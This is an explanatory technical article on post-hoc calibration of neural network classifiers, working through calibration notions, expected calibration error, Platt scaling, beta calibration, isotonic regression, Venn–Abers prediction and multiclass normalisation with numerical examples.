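# Post-hoc calibration of neural network classifiers, and how it differs from decalibration

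## What calibration means and what a correction after training has to work with

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier also gives each class a probability, which matters to anyone deciding how to act on the result. The classifier is calibrated if the classes occur as often as its probabilities predict. Many trained networks, especially deep ones, are poorly calibrated. Post-hoc calibration methods correct the probabilities after training without changing the network. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) introduced decalibration, which uses much of the same mathematics to measure how uncertain the probabilities are.

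Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 0.9, where confidence means the probability of the class it ranks highest. If it were calibrated, about 900 of those labels would be right, but only 780 are. The problem shows only over many cases, because a label with a 90 per cent chance of being right is still wrong one time in ten. Weather forecasters knew this early. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 per cent, which is about right, and 8 of the 15 between 40 and 49 per cent, which is somewhat too often.

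The gap between a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.78 can cost money. Suppose a human check of an image costs 1 unit and an uncaught wrong label costs 5. Skipping the check pays whenever the chance of error is below one in five, so a user who believes the 0.9 skips it for all 1,000 images and expects to lose 500 units. The 220 errors cost 1,100, while checking every image would have cost 1,000. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) names two guarantees that perfect calibration gives a decision maker, and this user has lost both. "No surprises" means that people's losses match their expectations on average. "No regrets" means that acting on the probabilities at face value does at least as well as any other rule based on them.

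### From logits to log loss

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1 after exponentiation, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result.

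The usual way to score such probabilities is by the probability given to the true class. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithm of this probability over all labelled examples, and the log loss is its negative average. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is the one with probability 0.665, and 2.41 if it is the one with probability 0.090. The loss is infinite if the true class has probability zero.

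The 1,000 images show how log loss relates to calibration. Suppose there are only two classes, so the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.9 on the 780 images it got right and 0.1 on the other 220. The log loss is then 0.78 × 0.105 + 0.22 × 2.303 = 0.589. If it had predicted the same labels with a probability of 0.78 each time, the log loss would have been 0.527, the lowest that any single probability can achieve. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as a standard result that the expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A loss with that property is called a proper score. Networks usually train on log loss but can still be miscalibrated on new data, because training minimizes the loss only on the training data.

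### Full, class-wise and top-class calibration

With more than two classes, "the probabilities match the frequencies" can mean several things. In the definitions below, $f(X)$ is the classifier's vector of probabilities for an input $X$, $f_k(X)$ is the entry for class $k$, and $Y$ is the true class.

Full calibration takes all inputs that received the same vector and requires the classes among them to occur in those proportions: $P(Y = k \mid f(X)) = f_k(X)$ for every class $k$. Class-wise calibration looks at one class at a time. Among all inputs where class $k$ received probability $s$, a share $s$ must belong to class $k$, whatever the other entries were: $P(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s) = s$. Top-class calibration considers only the highest-ranked class, and requires that the label be right on a share $s$ of the inputs with confidence $s$. (The literature also calls full calibration canonical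 or auto-calibration, and top-class calibration confidence calibration. Guo and colleagues called the top-class notion "perfect calibration", which it is not.)

Full calibration implies both of the others. The inputs on which class $k$ received 0.4 fall into groups with identical vectors; if class $k$ makes up 40 per cent of every such group, it makes up 40 per cent of them all together. The same averaging works for the top class. It is tempting to go on and rank class-wise calibration above top-class calibration, and Silva Filho and colleagues do describe the notions as increasingly strong, but they add an exception in a footnote. Their example has 40 inputs in four groups of ten:

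| Predicted probabilities (classes 1, 2, 3) | True members of classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 received a probability of 0.4 on twenty inputs and is the true class of 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40 per cent. The probabilities also match the frequencies for every other class and value, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated. The inputs whose highest probability is 0.4 are the twenty in the first two rows. The predicted label is right on 4 + 3 = 7 of them, or 35 per cent, so the classifier is not top-class calibrated.

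Top-class calibration does not imply class-wise calibration either. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that always assigns three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, when their actual frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top class is right 40 per cent of the time, as forecast, but the other two probabilities are badly off, and the classifier never predicts the most common class. Full calibration is therefore stronger than both class-wise and top-class calibration, and neither of those implies the other. With two classes, class-wise and full calibration coincide, because one probability fixes the other. Top-class calibration is still weaker, because a classifier that is underconfident when it predicts one class and overconfident when it predicts the other can be right on average.

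Which notion a user needs depends on the decision. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. That decision uses the confidence and nothing else, so top-class calibration is enough. (The image-checking example above is of the same kind.)

Class-wise calibration matters when a decision depends on the probability of one particular event, whether or not that event ranks highest. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without it has a loss of 0.9, the best policy is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone can apply that threshold directly to a calibrated forecast, and someone with different losses can apply a different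 threshold to the same forecast. A screening programme that watches for one disease among many likewise needs a calibrated probability for that disease.

A choice among several treatments, each good for some diseases and harmful for others, depends on the whole probability vector. Full calibration covers every such choice, but it is very hard to verify. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) cites a 2024 result that testing it without further assumptions takes a number of examples exponential in the number of classes. An easier check is possible if the user knows the decisions in advance. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) compares the benefit a user would expect if the probabilities were true with the benefit the user actually gets, over every range of expected benefit. This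 check provides little information about decisions that weren't listed, but that limitation seems acceptable for most practical purposes.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Two inputs rarely receive exactly the same confidence, so people group predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct labels in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration. The 1,000 images would appear as a point at 0.9 across and 0.78 up, below the diagonal, where overconfident predictions lie. Checking top-class calibration takes one diagram, and checking class-wise calibration takes one for each class.

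Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is how many there are, and $n$ is the total. Put the 1,000 images together with another 1,000 on which the classifier was less confident:

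| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 400 | 0.50 | 220 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 600 | 0.70 | 390 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 780 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The bins hold 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the images, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.085. The difference between overall confidence (0.76) and overall accuracy (0.695) is only 0.065, because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly cancels overconfidence in the other two. The absolute value in the formula prevents cancelling between bins but not within them, and the result depends on the choice of bins.

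A low ECE does not make a classifier good. Consider a forecast that ignores the input and always gives the overall class frequencies, such as one third for each species in a flower collection with three equally common species. Every flower receives the same prediction, and the species occur in the predicted proportions, so the forecast is fully calibrated and its class-wise ECE is zero. But it is useless for telling the species apart. Its log loss is 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), compared with zero for a classifier that is always certain and always right.

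Calibration therefore describes groups of inputs, and the classifier itself determines those groups. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow a 60 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of rain without contradiction, because each probability is an average over a different set of days. For the same reason, a risk score can be calibrated over all patients but quite wrong for those with an unusual medical history.

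### A frozen network and a calibration set

Post-hoc calibration starts after training. The parameters of the network $f$ stay fixed, and a calibration map $g$ replaces the output $f(x)$ with $g(f(x))$. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) stress in *CalArena* that the map needs only the network's predictions, so the method works even on a model whose internals nobody can inspect. Using only the predictions also limits the correction, because two images with the same output get the same corrected output, even if one is easy to classify and the other is hard.

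Most of these maps need only the probabilities. The logarithms of softmax probabilities differ from the original logits only by an additive constant, which softmax ignores, so little is lost apart from rounding at extreme confidences. Berta and colleagues fitted three logit-based maps on image classifiers, using either raw logits or log-probabilities, and found that the log-probabilities never did significantly worse.

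Choosing the map requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. The usual procedure picks the map that maximizes the log-likelihood of those labels. Guo and colleagues note that the held-out data already used to tune the network's settings can also serve as the calibration set, and they assume that these data come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will later receive.

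The maps are simple because calibration sets tend to be small. With 1,000 images at confidence 0.9, a true accuracy of 0.78 can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.013. If the same images are spread over fifty confidence levels, each level has twenty images and a standard error of around 0.09, nearly as large as the 0.12 error that needs correcting. A map with one or two adjustable numbers avoids this problem by using every example to estimate those same numbers, but it can correct only miscalibration of roughly the assumed shape.

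The training set is far larger, but it is a poor choice for fitting the correction because a network that has nearly memorised its training examples behaves differently on them than on new inputs. Guo and colleagues explain that once the network labels almost every training example correctly, training keeps raising its confidence because that is the only way left to reduce the training loss. This does not harm calibration on the training set, where confidence and accuracy are both near 1, but the network is similarly confident on new inputs and less accurate.

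Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, followed this in a network that learned to tell cars from trucks from 10,000 synthetic images. Early in training, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although the network still mislabelled more than a fifth of the test images. By the end, the training ECE was nearly zero and the test ECE had risen close to the test error, because when every confidence is close to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the error rate. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, found the same split in a small image classifier trained with Muon, a recent optimisation method. Training ECE fell to near zero while test ECE stayed high. Unlike Carrell and colleagues, they found that training ECE rose before it fell, but this difference matters less here because a calibration map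 is applied to the finished network.

A map fitted on such training data would find no overconfidence to correct, and may even add to it. If the network gave 1,000 training images a confidence of 0.9 and classified them all correctly, the best fit would push 0.9 towards 1. The map would then do the same to 1,000 new images, of which the network gets only 780 right. The user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn warns of this bias towards 0 and 1 in *Probability calibration*. For cases where labelled data are too scarce to set some aside, Silva Filho and colleagues describe splitting the data into three parts, training a network on two and fitting its map on the third, so that no map is fitted on examples its own network has seen. The parts are then rotated, and the three corrected classifiers are averaged.

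We can correct a frozen network's outputs by searching for a map that gives the probabilities that best fit the labelled data. Hofman and colleagues instead use such maps for decalibration, which explores how far the probabilities can move from the best fit and still fit the data acceptably well.

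## Two-class scores: Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

With two classes, a calibration map only has to turn one number into another. Call the classes positive and negative. The softmax then depends only on the difference $s$ between their logits, and the probability of the positive class is $\sigma(s)$, where

$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

is the sigmoid function. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at $u = 0$. Its inverse, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, recovers the score from a probability $p$. Many two-class networks produce $s$ directly as their only logit.

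John Platt designed Platt scaling, one of the earliest maps for such scores, for support vector machines rather than neural networks. He introduced it in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999). A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, and its score for an input reflects how far the input lies from the boundary and on which side. The score has no upper or lower limit, so it needs a map to turn it into a probability.

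### Platt scaling

The map has two adjustable numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$g(s) = \sigma(as + b).$$

The slope $a$ sets how quickly the probability changes with the score, and the probability crosses 0.5 at $s = -b/a$. When the score is a network's logit, setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves the network's probability unchanged, and fitting only $a$ with $b = 0$ gives temperature scaling.

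The fit minimizes log loss on the calibration set. If example $i$ has score $s_i$, corrected probability $p_i = g(s_i)$ and target $t_i$ (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), the quantity to minimize is

$$-\sum_i \bigl[t_i \log p_i + (1 - t_i)\log(1 - p_i)\bigr].$$

At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so $\sum_i (t_i - p_i) = 0$ and $\sum_i s_i(t_i - p_i) = 0$. The average corrected probability therefore equals the share of positives, and the remaining errors have no linear trend in the score. They can still have a curved trend. For example, the fitted map may be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

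Targets of exactly 1 and 0 cause trouble on small calibration sets. Suppose ten positives all score 1 and ten negatives all score −1. Every increase in $a$ then lowers the loss, so the fit has no finite solution, and the map approaches complete certainty on the evidence of twenty examples. Platt replaced the targets with

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2},$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. These values come from Bayes' rule. Let $q$ be the unknown probability that another example like the $N_+$ positives would also be positive, and treat every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After $N_+$ positives in a row, the density of $q$ is proportional to $q^{N_+}$, and its mean is $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$. The same argument for the negatives gives $t_-$. With ten examples in each class the targets are 0.917 and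 0.083, and the fit settles at $a = \log 11 \approx 2.40$ and $b = 0$. With 1,000 positives the target is 0.999, so the adjustment fades as data accumulate.

As with neural networks, the training data are unsuitable for fitting the map. A support vector machine is trained to keep a strip around its boundary, called the margin, clear of training examples, so many of them score exactly 1 or −1. The scores of new inputs rarely follow that pattern. Platt therefore either held back 30 per cent of the data to fit the sigmoid or used the three-part cross-validation described in the previous section.

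He also published pseudo-code for the fit. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) described several faults in it in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. The search was not guaranteed to reach the minimum, and the loop that computed the loss mistakenly used the last example's target for every example. The code also had a rounding problem. When $as + b = 64$, the true value of $1 - p$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$, but double precision rounds $p$ to 1, so the computed value of $1 - p$ is 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, for which Platt's code substituted −200.

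The repair rewrites the loss so that $1 - p$ never appears. With $u = as + b$, the loss on one example is

$$(1-t)\,u + \log(1 + e^{-u}) \ \text{ if } u \ge 0, \qquad -t\,u + \log(1 + e^{u}) \ \text{ if } u < 0.$$

The two expressions are algebraically equal, but choosing between them by the sign of $u$ keeps the exponential at or below 1, so it cannot overflow. Lin and colleagues also proved that the loss is convex in $a$ and $b$, with a single lowest point unless all the scores are identical. Newton's method reaches that point if it halves any step that fails to lower the loss enough. They compared this procedure with Platt's code, after fixing the bug in its loop, on 110 fitting problems from each of two data sets. The two methods did equally well on the first data set. On the second, Platt's code averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and ended at a mean loss of 158.62, against 157.83 and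 no overflows for the new procedure. The difference in loss is small, but the errors would have been hard for a user to diagnose. The widely used library LIBSVM adopted the new procedure.

### When the sigmoid has the right shape

Bayes' rule shows exactly when some choice of $a$ and $b$ gives the true probabilities. Let $p_1(s)$ and $p_0(s)$ be the densities of the score among positives and negatives, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the overall shares of the two classes. Then

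$$P(Y = 1 \mid s) = \frac{\pi_1 p_1(s)}{\pi_1 p_1(s) + \pi_0 p_0(s)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_1(s)}{p_0(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right).$$

This equals $\sigma(as + b)$ at every score if and only if the log ratio of the two densities is a straight line in $s$.

Two Gaussians with the same variance $v$ and means $m_1$ and $m_0$ meet the condition. The squared terms cancel in the log ratio, which leaves

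$$a = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{v}, \qquad b = \frac{m_0^2 - m_1^2}{2v} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

For example, suppose a network's logits have mean 2 among positives and −1 among negatives, with a variance of 3 in both classes, and the classes are equally common. Then $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, so the slope of the original logits is right, but the network's original probabilities are all too high. If negatives were four times as common as positives, $a$ would stay at 1 and $b$ would fall by a further 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

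Platt based the sigmoid on the scores of actual support vector machines, whose distributions were far from Gaussian. Between the margins the densities appeared to be exponential, as the blog post *svm probabilities* (2013) also recounts. The logarithm of an exponential density is linear, so the log ratio of two such densities is also linear, and the sigmoid follows without any Gaussians. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) is therefore historically wrong to present equal-variance Gaussians as the assumption from which Platt scaling proceeds. More generally, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that many pairs of distributions lead to a sigmoid, so using one does not amount to assuming normality. The log ratio of the two class densities must still be linear in the score, and nothing in the training of a classifier enforces this.

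### Sigmoids on probabilities and on logits

A support vector machine outputs only a raw score, but a network gives both a logit and a probability, and the choice of input changes which corrections Platt scaling can make. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues distinguish between $\sigma(ap + b)$, which uses the probability and which they take from scikit-learn, and $\sigma(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b)$, which uses the logit.

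Platt scaling can leave probabilities unchanged when it is applied to the logit, but not when it is applied to the probability $p$, because $\sigma(ap + b)$ is never a straight line in $p$. Applying it to the probabilities of a perfectly calibrated classifier therefore makes them worse. For example, the map that keeps 0.1 and 0.9 fixed has $a = 5.49$ and $b = -2.75$. It turns 0.7 into 0.75 and 0.99 into 0.94, and it cannot produce any probability above 0.94.

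Overconfidence exposes the same weakness. The overconfident classifier in the previous section was right on 78 per cent of the images to which it gave a confidence of 0.9. Both kinds of map can send 0.9 to 0.78 (and, by symmetry, 0.1 to 0.22), but they treat other values differently:

| Original probability | Sigmoid of the probability | Sigmoid of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
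| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the probability scale, 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same input, so they receive nearly the same output. On the logit scale, they are roughly as far apart as 0.9 and 0.99, and the map keeps them distinct. Any slope between 0 and 1 on logits moves probabilities towards the centre. Silva Filho and colleagues say that Platt scaling cannot fix overconfidence because a sigmoid pushes probabilities away from the centre, but this criticism applies only to the sigmoid of a probability, and the table shows that it is slightly too strong even there.

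### Beta calibration and quadratic scaling

Platt scaling on logits treats the two ends of the probability range alike, apart from the shift. Beta calibration gives each end its own slope. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, introduced it as an alternative for classifiers whose scores do not look normal. In the notation used here, the map is

$$g(p) = \sigma\bigl(a_1 \log p - a_0 \log(1 - p) + b\bigr), \qquad a_1, a_0 \ge 0.$$

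When $p$ is near 0, $\log(1-p)$ is close to zero, so $a_1$ affects the result far more than $a_0$ does. The reverse holds when $p$ is near 1. For example, with $a_1 = 1$, $a_0 = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a probability of 0.01 stays at 0.01, while 0.99 drops to 0.91. These values suit a classifier whose low probabilities for the positive class are reliable but whose high ones are overconfident. Setting $a_1 = a_0$ recovers Platt scaling on logits, and setting both to 1 with $b = 0$ leaves every probability unchanged.

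The name comes from the beta distribution, a family of densities on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to $p^{c-1}(1-p)^{d-1}$. If the probabilities that a classifier gives to positives follow one beta distribution and those it gives to negatives follow another, the log ratio of the densities is a weighted sum of $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ plus a constant, as in the map. The map can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression with $\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$ as the two inputs. In *Beyond sigmoids*, Kull and colleagues (2017) report that beta calibration learns a function close to the identity when the classifier is already calibrated, and they use this property to build a statistical test for miscalibration.

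An experiment by Silva Filho and colleagues shows why working with logarithms helps. They built two classifiers on synthetic data with one input $x$, an underconfident one with output $\sigma(0.01x)$ and an overconfident one with output $\sigma(0.05x)$. Platt scaling on the probabilities improved the underconfident classifier but did little for the other. After beta calibration, the two had almost identical reliability diagrams, because their logits differ only by a factor of five and a map with free slopes on the log scale can correct for that factor. The corrected diagrams were still imperfect. Beta calibration helped the overconfident classifier at probabilities below 0.5 but did little above, because no map in the family had quite the right shape.

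Quadratic scaling spends its third parameter on curvature:

$$g(s) = \sigma(cs^2 + as + b).$$

Berta and colleagues derived it from Gaussian scores with unequal variances, $v_1$ among positives and $v_0$ among negatives. The squared terms then no longer cancel, and $c = \frac{1}{2v_0} - \frac{1}{2v_1}$. They argue that the variances are not guaranteed to be equal in practice, even in the idealised case of a logistic regression classifier on Gaussian data.

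The curve can turn downwards. Suppose the positives have mean 1 and variance 1, the negatives have mean −1 and variance 4, and the classes are equally common. The true map is then $\sigma(-0.375s^2 + 1.25s + 0.318)$. It peaks at a probability of 0.80 when $s = 1.67$ and falls to 0.34 at $s = 4$, because the wider distribution of negatives dominates far from the centre on both sides. Platt cited this reversal as a drawback of an earlier proposal to fit two Gaussians with different variances. Berta and colleagues prove that the output is still calibrated in their Gaussian setting. If several scores map to the same output $p$, a share $p of the examples at each score is positive, so the share is also $p$ when those examples are combined. Whether to allow reversals then depends on how much one trusts the fit at extreme scores, where a calibration set usually has few examples.

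### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Unlike the maps so far, histogram binning doesn't use a formula chosen before seeing the data. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, calculates the proportion of positives among the calibration examples in each bin, and assigns that proportion to every new input whose probability falls in the bin. If the bin from 0.8 to 1 holds 1,000 calibration examples, of which 780 are positive, inputs with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.99 both get 0.78.

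The bins may have equal widths or equal numbers of examples. Equal widths can leave some bins almost empty when a classifier's outputs cluster near 0 and 1. Berta and colleagues' implementation assigns an empty bin the overall share of positives, so a bin with a probability of 0.3 could sit next to one with 0.9. Equal counts avoid empty bins but make some bins very wide. Bayesian binning into quantiles averages over many ways of drawing equal-count bins, so the result depends little on any one of them. Another variant first fits a smooth map such as Platt's, then assigns each bin the average of that map instead of the share of positives. Silva Filho and colleagues cite a finding that this variant calibrates better with smaller calibration sets.

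Binning can also assign a lower probability to a higher score, which most users would be willing to rule out. For example, a bin with twenty examples can by chance have fewer positives than the bin below it. Isotonic regression assumes only that the map from score to probability never decreases, and it determines the bins from the data. It finds fitted values $g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_n$, in order of score, that minimize $\sum_i (g_i - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative.

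A short procedure called pooling adjacent violators finds the solution. It starts with each label as its own fitted value, looks for neighbours in the wrong order, and replaces them with their average. Take five calibration examples with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score:

| Score | Label | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

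Only the second and third labels are out of order. Their average is 0.5, which fits between the 0 below and the 1 above, so the procedure stops. Pooling can also create a new violation. With labels 1, 1, 0, the last two average 0.5, which is less than the 1 before them, so all three merge into a block with the value 2/3. Each block's value is the share of positives in it, as in histogram binning.

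Arad and Rosset (2025) note in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* that the fitted values that minimize the squared error above also minimize any other proper score. No non-decreasing map therefore has a lower log loss on the calibration set than the isotonic fit.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, list isotonic regression together with the ROC convex hull method, and the example shows the connection. A ROC curve plots the share of positives above a decision threshold against the share of negatives above it as the threshold falls. With the five examples, the curve rises to 2/3 as the threshold passes the two highest scores, moves right for the negative at 0.60, rises again for the positive at 0.35 and moves right for the last negative. The convex hull bridges the resulting dent with a straight line that spans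 the examples at 0.60 and 0.35, the same two that isotonic regression pooled.

### Ties and how to remove them

Pooling gives the examples at 0.35 and 0.60 the same probability although their scores differed, so a user who wants to rank cases can no longer tell them apart. Silva Filho and colleagues call this loss of information grouping loss and list it as a drawback of both binning and isotonic regression. A tie may reflect a real absence of difference when the calibration set is large, but with only five examples, this one reflects a single label that happened to come out of order.

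The values at the ends can do more harm. Based on a single negative, the fit assigns a probability of 0 to every input scoring 0.20 or less. If one such input is positive, the log loss is infinite. A common remedy is to replace 0 and 1 with $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, but the choice of $\varepsilon$ then determines how much each such mistake adds to the log loss.

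Centred isotonic regression removes most ties by placing each pooled value at the average score of its block and drawing straight lines between these points. The block in the example has an average score of 0.475 and a pooled value of 0.5, so the map passes through (0.475, 0.5). An input scoring 0.35 lies on the line from (0.20, 0) to this point and gets 0.27, while one scoring 0.60 gets more than 0.5. This restores the original order of the inputs, and the map still never decreases.

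Spline methods replace the steps with a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, fit theirs indirectly. They sort the calibration examples by score and record, for each fraction $t$ of the examples, the share $h(t)$ of the whole set that is both positive and within the lowest-scoring fraction $t$. Increasing $t$ by $dt$ adds a thin slice of examples and increases $h$ by $dt$ times the share of positives in that slice. The slope of $h$ is therefore the probability of a positive at the slice's score.

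In the five-example set, $h$ takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The slopes between successive points are the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, which are too rough to use as a calibration map. A cubic spline with few knots, fitted to the points by least squares, has a smoother slope, which serves as the map. Isotonic regression is closely related, since its fitted values are the slopes of the highest convex curve that stays on or below the same points.

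Gupta and colleagues tried this on DenseNet-40, a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, and treated a correct top label as the positive outcome. They measured calibration by the largest gap between the running totals of confidence and correct labels. On test images, the gap fell from 5.5 to 0.7 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 92.4 per cent because the map changed the confidence but not the chosen label. Their fit does not force the slope to stay between 0 and 1 or to rise with the score. They tested a version with the 0-to-1 limit but used the simpler one in all reported experiments. Berta and colleagues also describe a spline method that models the map directly and penalizes roughness. They find that smooth maps generally do better than stepped ones.

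### Venn–Abers calibration

A single fitted probability doesn't show how many examples it is based on. Venn–Abers calibration, which Berta and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, addresses this by fitting isotonic regression twice for every new case. One fit adds the case to the calibration set with label 0, and the other adds it with label 1. The method returns the case's fitted value from each fit, $p_0$ and $p_1$.

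Suppose a new case scores 0.65 in the running example. If we give it the label 0, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The first 1 and the two zeros after it are pooled into a block with an average of 1/3, so $p_0 = 0.33$. If we give it the label 1, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The new case then needs no pooling, so $p_1 = 1$. The gap is large because there are only five calibration examples. In a block of several hundred, one extra label hardly changes the average, so the two probabilities are nearly equal.

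One of the two fits used the new case's true label. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, it is indistinguishable from them once it has that label. The fitted value in each block is by construction the share of positives, so the probability from that fit is guaranteed to be calibrated for the new case too. This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the score densities, but the user does not know which of the two probabilities it applies to.

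Many decisions need a single number. A standard choice is

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1},$$

which gives 0.6 in the example. If the case turns out positive, reporting $p$ instead of $p_1$ costs an extra $\log(p_1/p)$ in log loss. If it turns out negative, reporting $p$ instead of $p_0$ costs an extra $\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$. The formula makes these two costs equal, which keeps the larger one as small as possible. It also pulls the prediction towards 0.5 when the gap is wide. For the positive outcome in the example, the ordinary isotonic fit would have given somewhere between 0.5 and 1, depending on how it filled the space between the examples at 0.60 and 0.70.

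### One class at a time

The usual way to apply a two-class method to $K$ classes is one-versus-rest. For each class $k$, this approach relabels the calibration set as "class $k$" or "anything else" and fits a map $g_k$ to the probability the network gave to class $k$. For a new input, each $g_k$ adjusts the network's probability for class $k$. The results rarely sum to 1, so each is divided by their total.

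Dividing the $K$ results by their sum can undo the correction. Suppose the maps are perfect in the class-wise sense, and $g_1$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 on a group of inputs, 60 per cent of which belong to class 1. The $K$ results sum to 1.2 on half of these inputs and to 0.8 on the other half. After division, class 1 has a probability of 0.5 on the first half and 0.75 on the second. If its true share is 60 per cent in both halves, both new probabilities are wrong, although the original 0.6 was right. Perfect class-wise maps guarantee a total of 1 only on average over all inputs, because the average of $g_k$ is then the overall share of class $k$.

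Arad and Rosset trace the problem to an assumption they call category independence, that the chance of class $k$ depends only on the network's probability for class $k$ and not on how it split the rest among the other classes. One-versus-rest gives class 1 the same value before the division whether the output is (0.8, 0.2, 0) or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the assumption held and every map were exact, the totals would all be 1 and the division would change nothing. A total far from 1 is therefore a sign that the assumption is false or the maps are noisy.

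When there are many classes, the map fitted for each class is likely to be noisy because it has few positive examples. A calibration set of 25,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes has only 25 positives for each map. Separate maps can also reverse the order of two classes' scores, so the correction may change the predicted label as well as its probability.

Flattened isotonic regression reduces the noise by pooling the data from all classes. It puts all the class probabilities into one list, labels each by whether its class is the correct one, and fits a single non-decreasing map. The 25,000 images then supply 25 million pairs of probability and label. Because every class shares the map, the ranking of classes never reverses, though ties can appear. The fit still doesn't account for the later division that makes each image's probabilities sum to 1.

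Arad and Rosset propose two methods that take the division into account. Their normalisation-aware version of flattened isotonic regression, NA-FIR, fits the shared map $g$ by minimizing the log loss of the final probabilities $g(p_k)/\sum_j g(p_j)$. Changing one value of $g$ now affects the probability of every class for an input, so the problem is no longer convex and pooling adjacent violators cannot solve it. The algorithm starts from the pooled blocks and repeatedly raises or lowers the value of a random block slightly. It keeps changes that raise the likelihood and occasionally keeps ones that lower it, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

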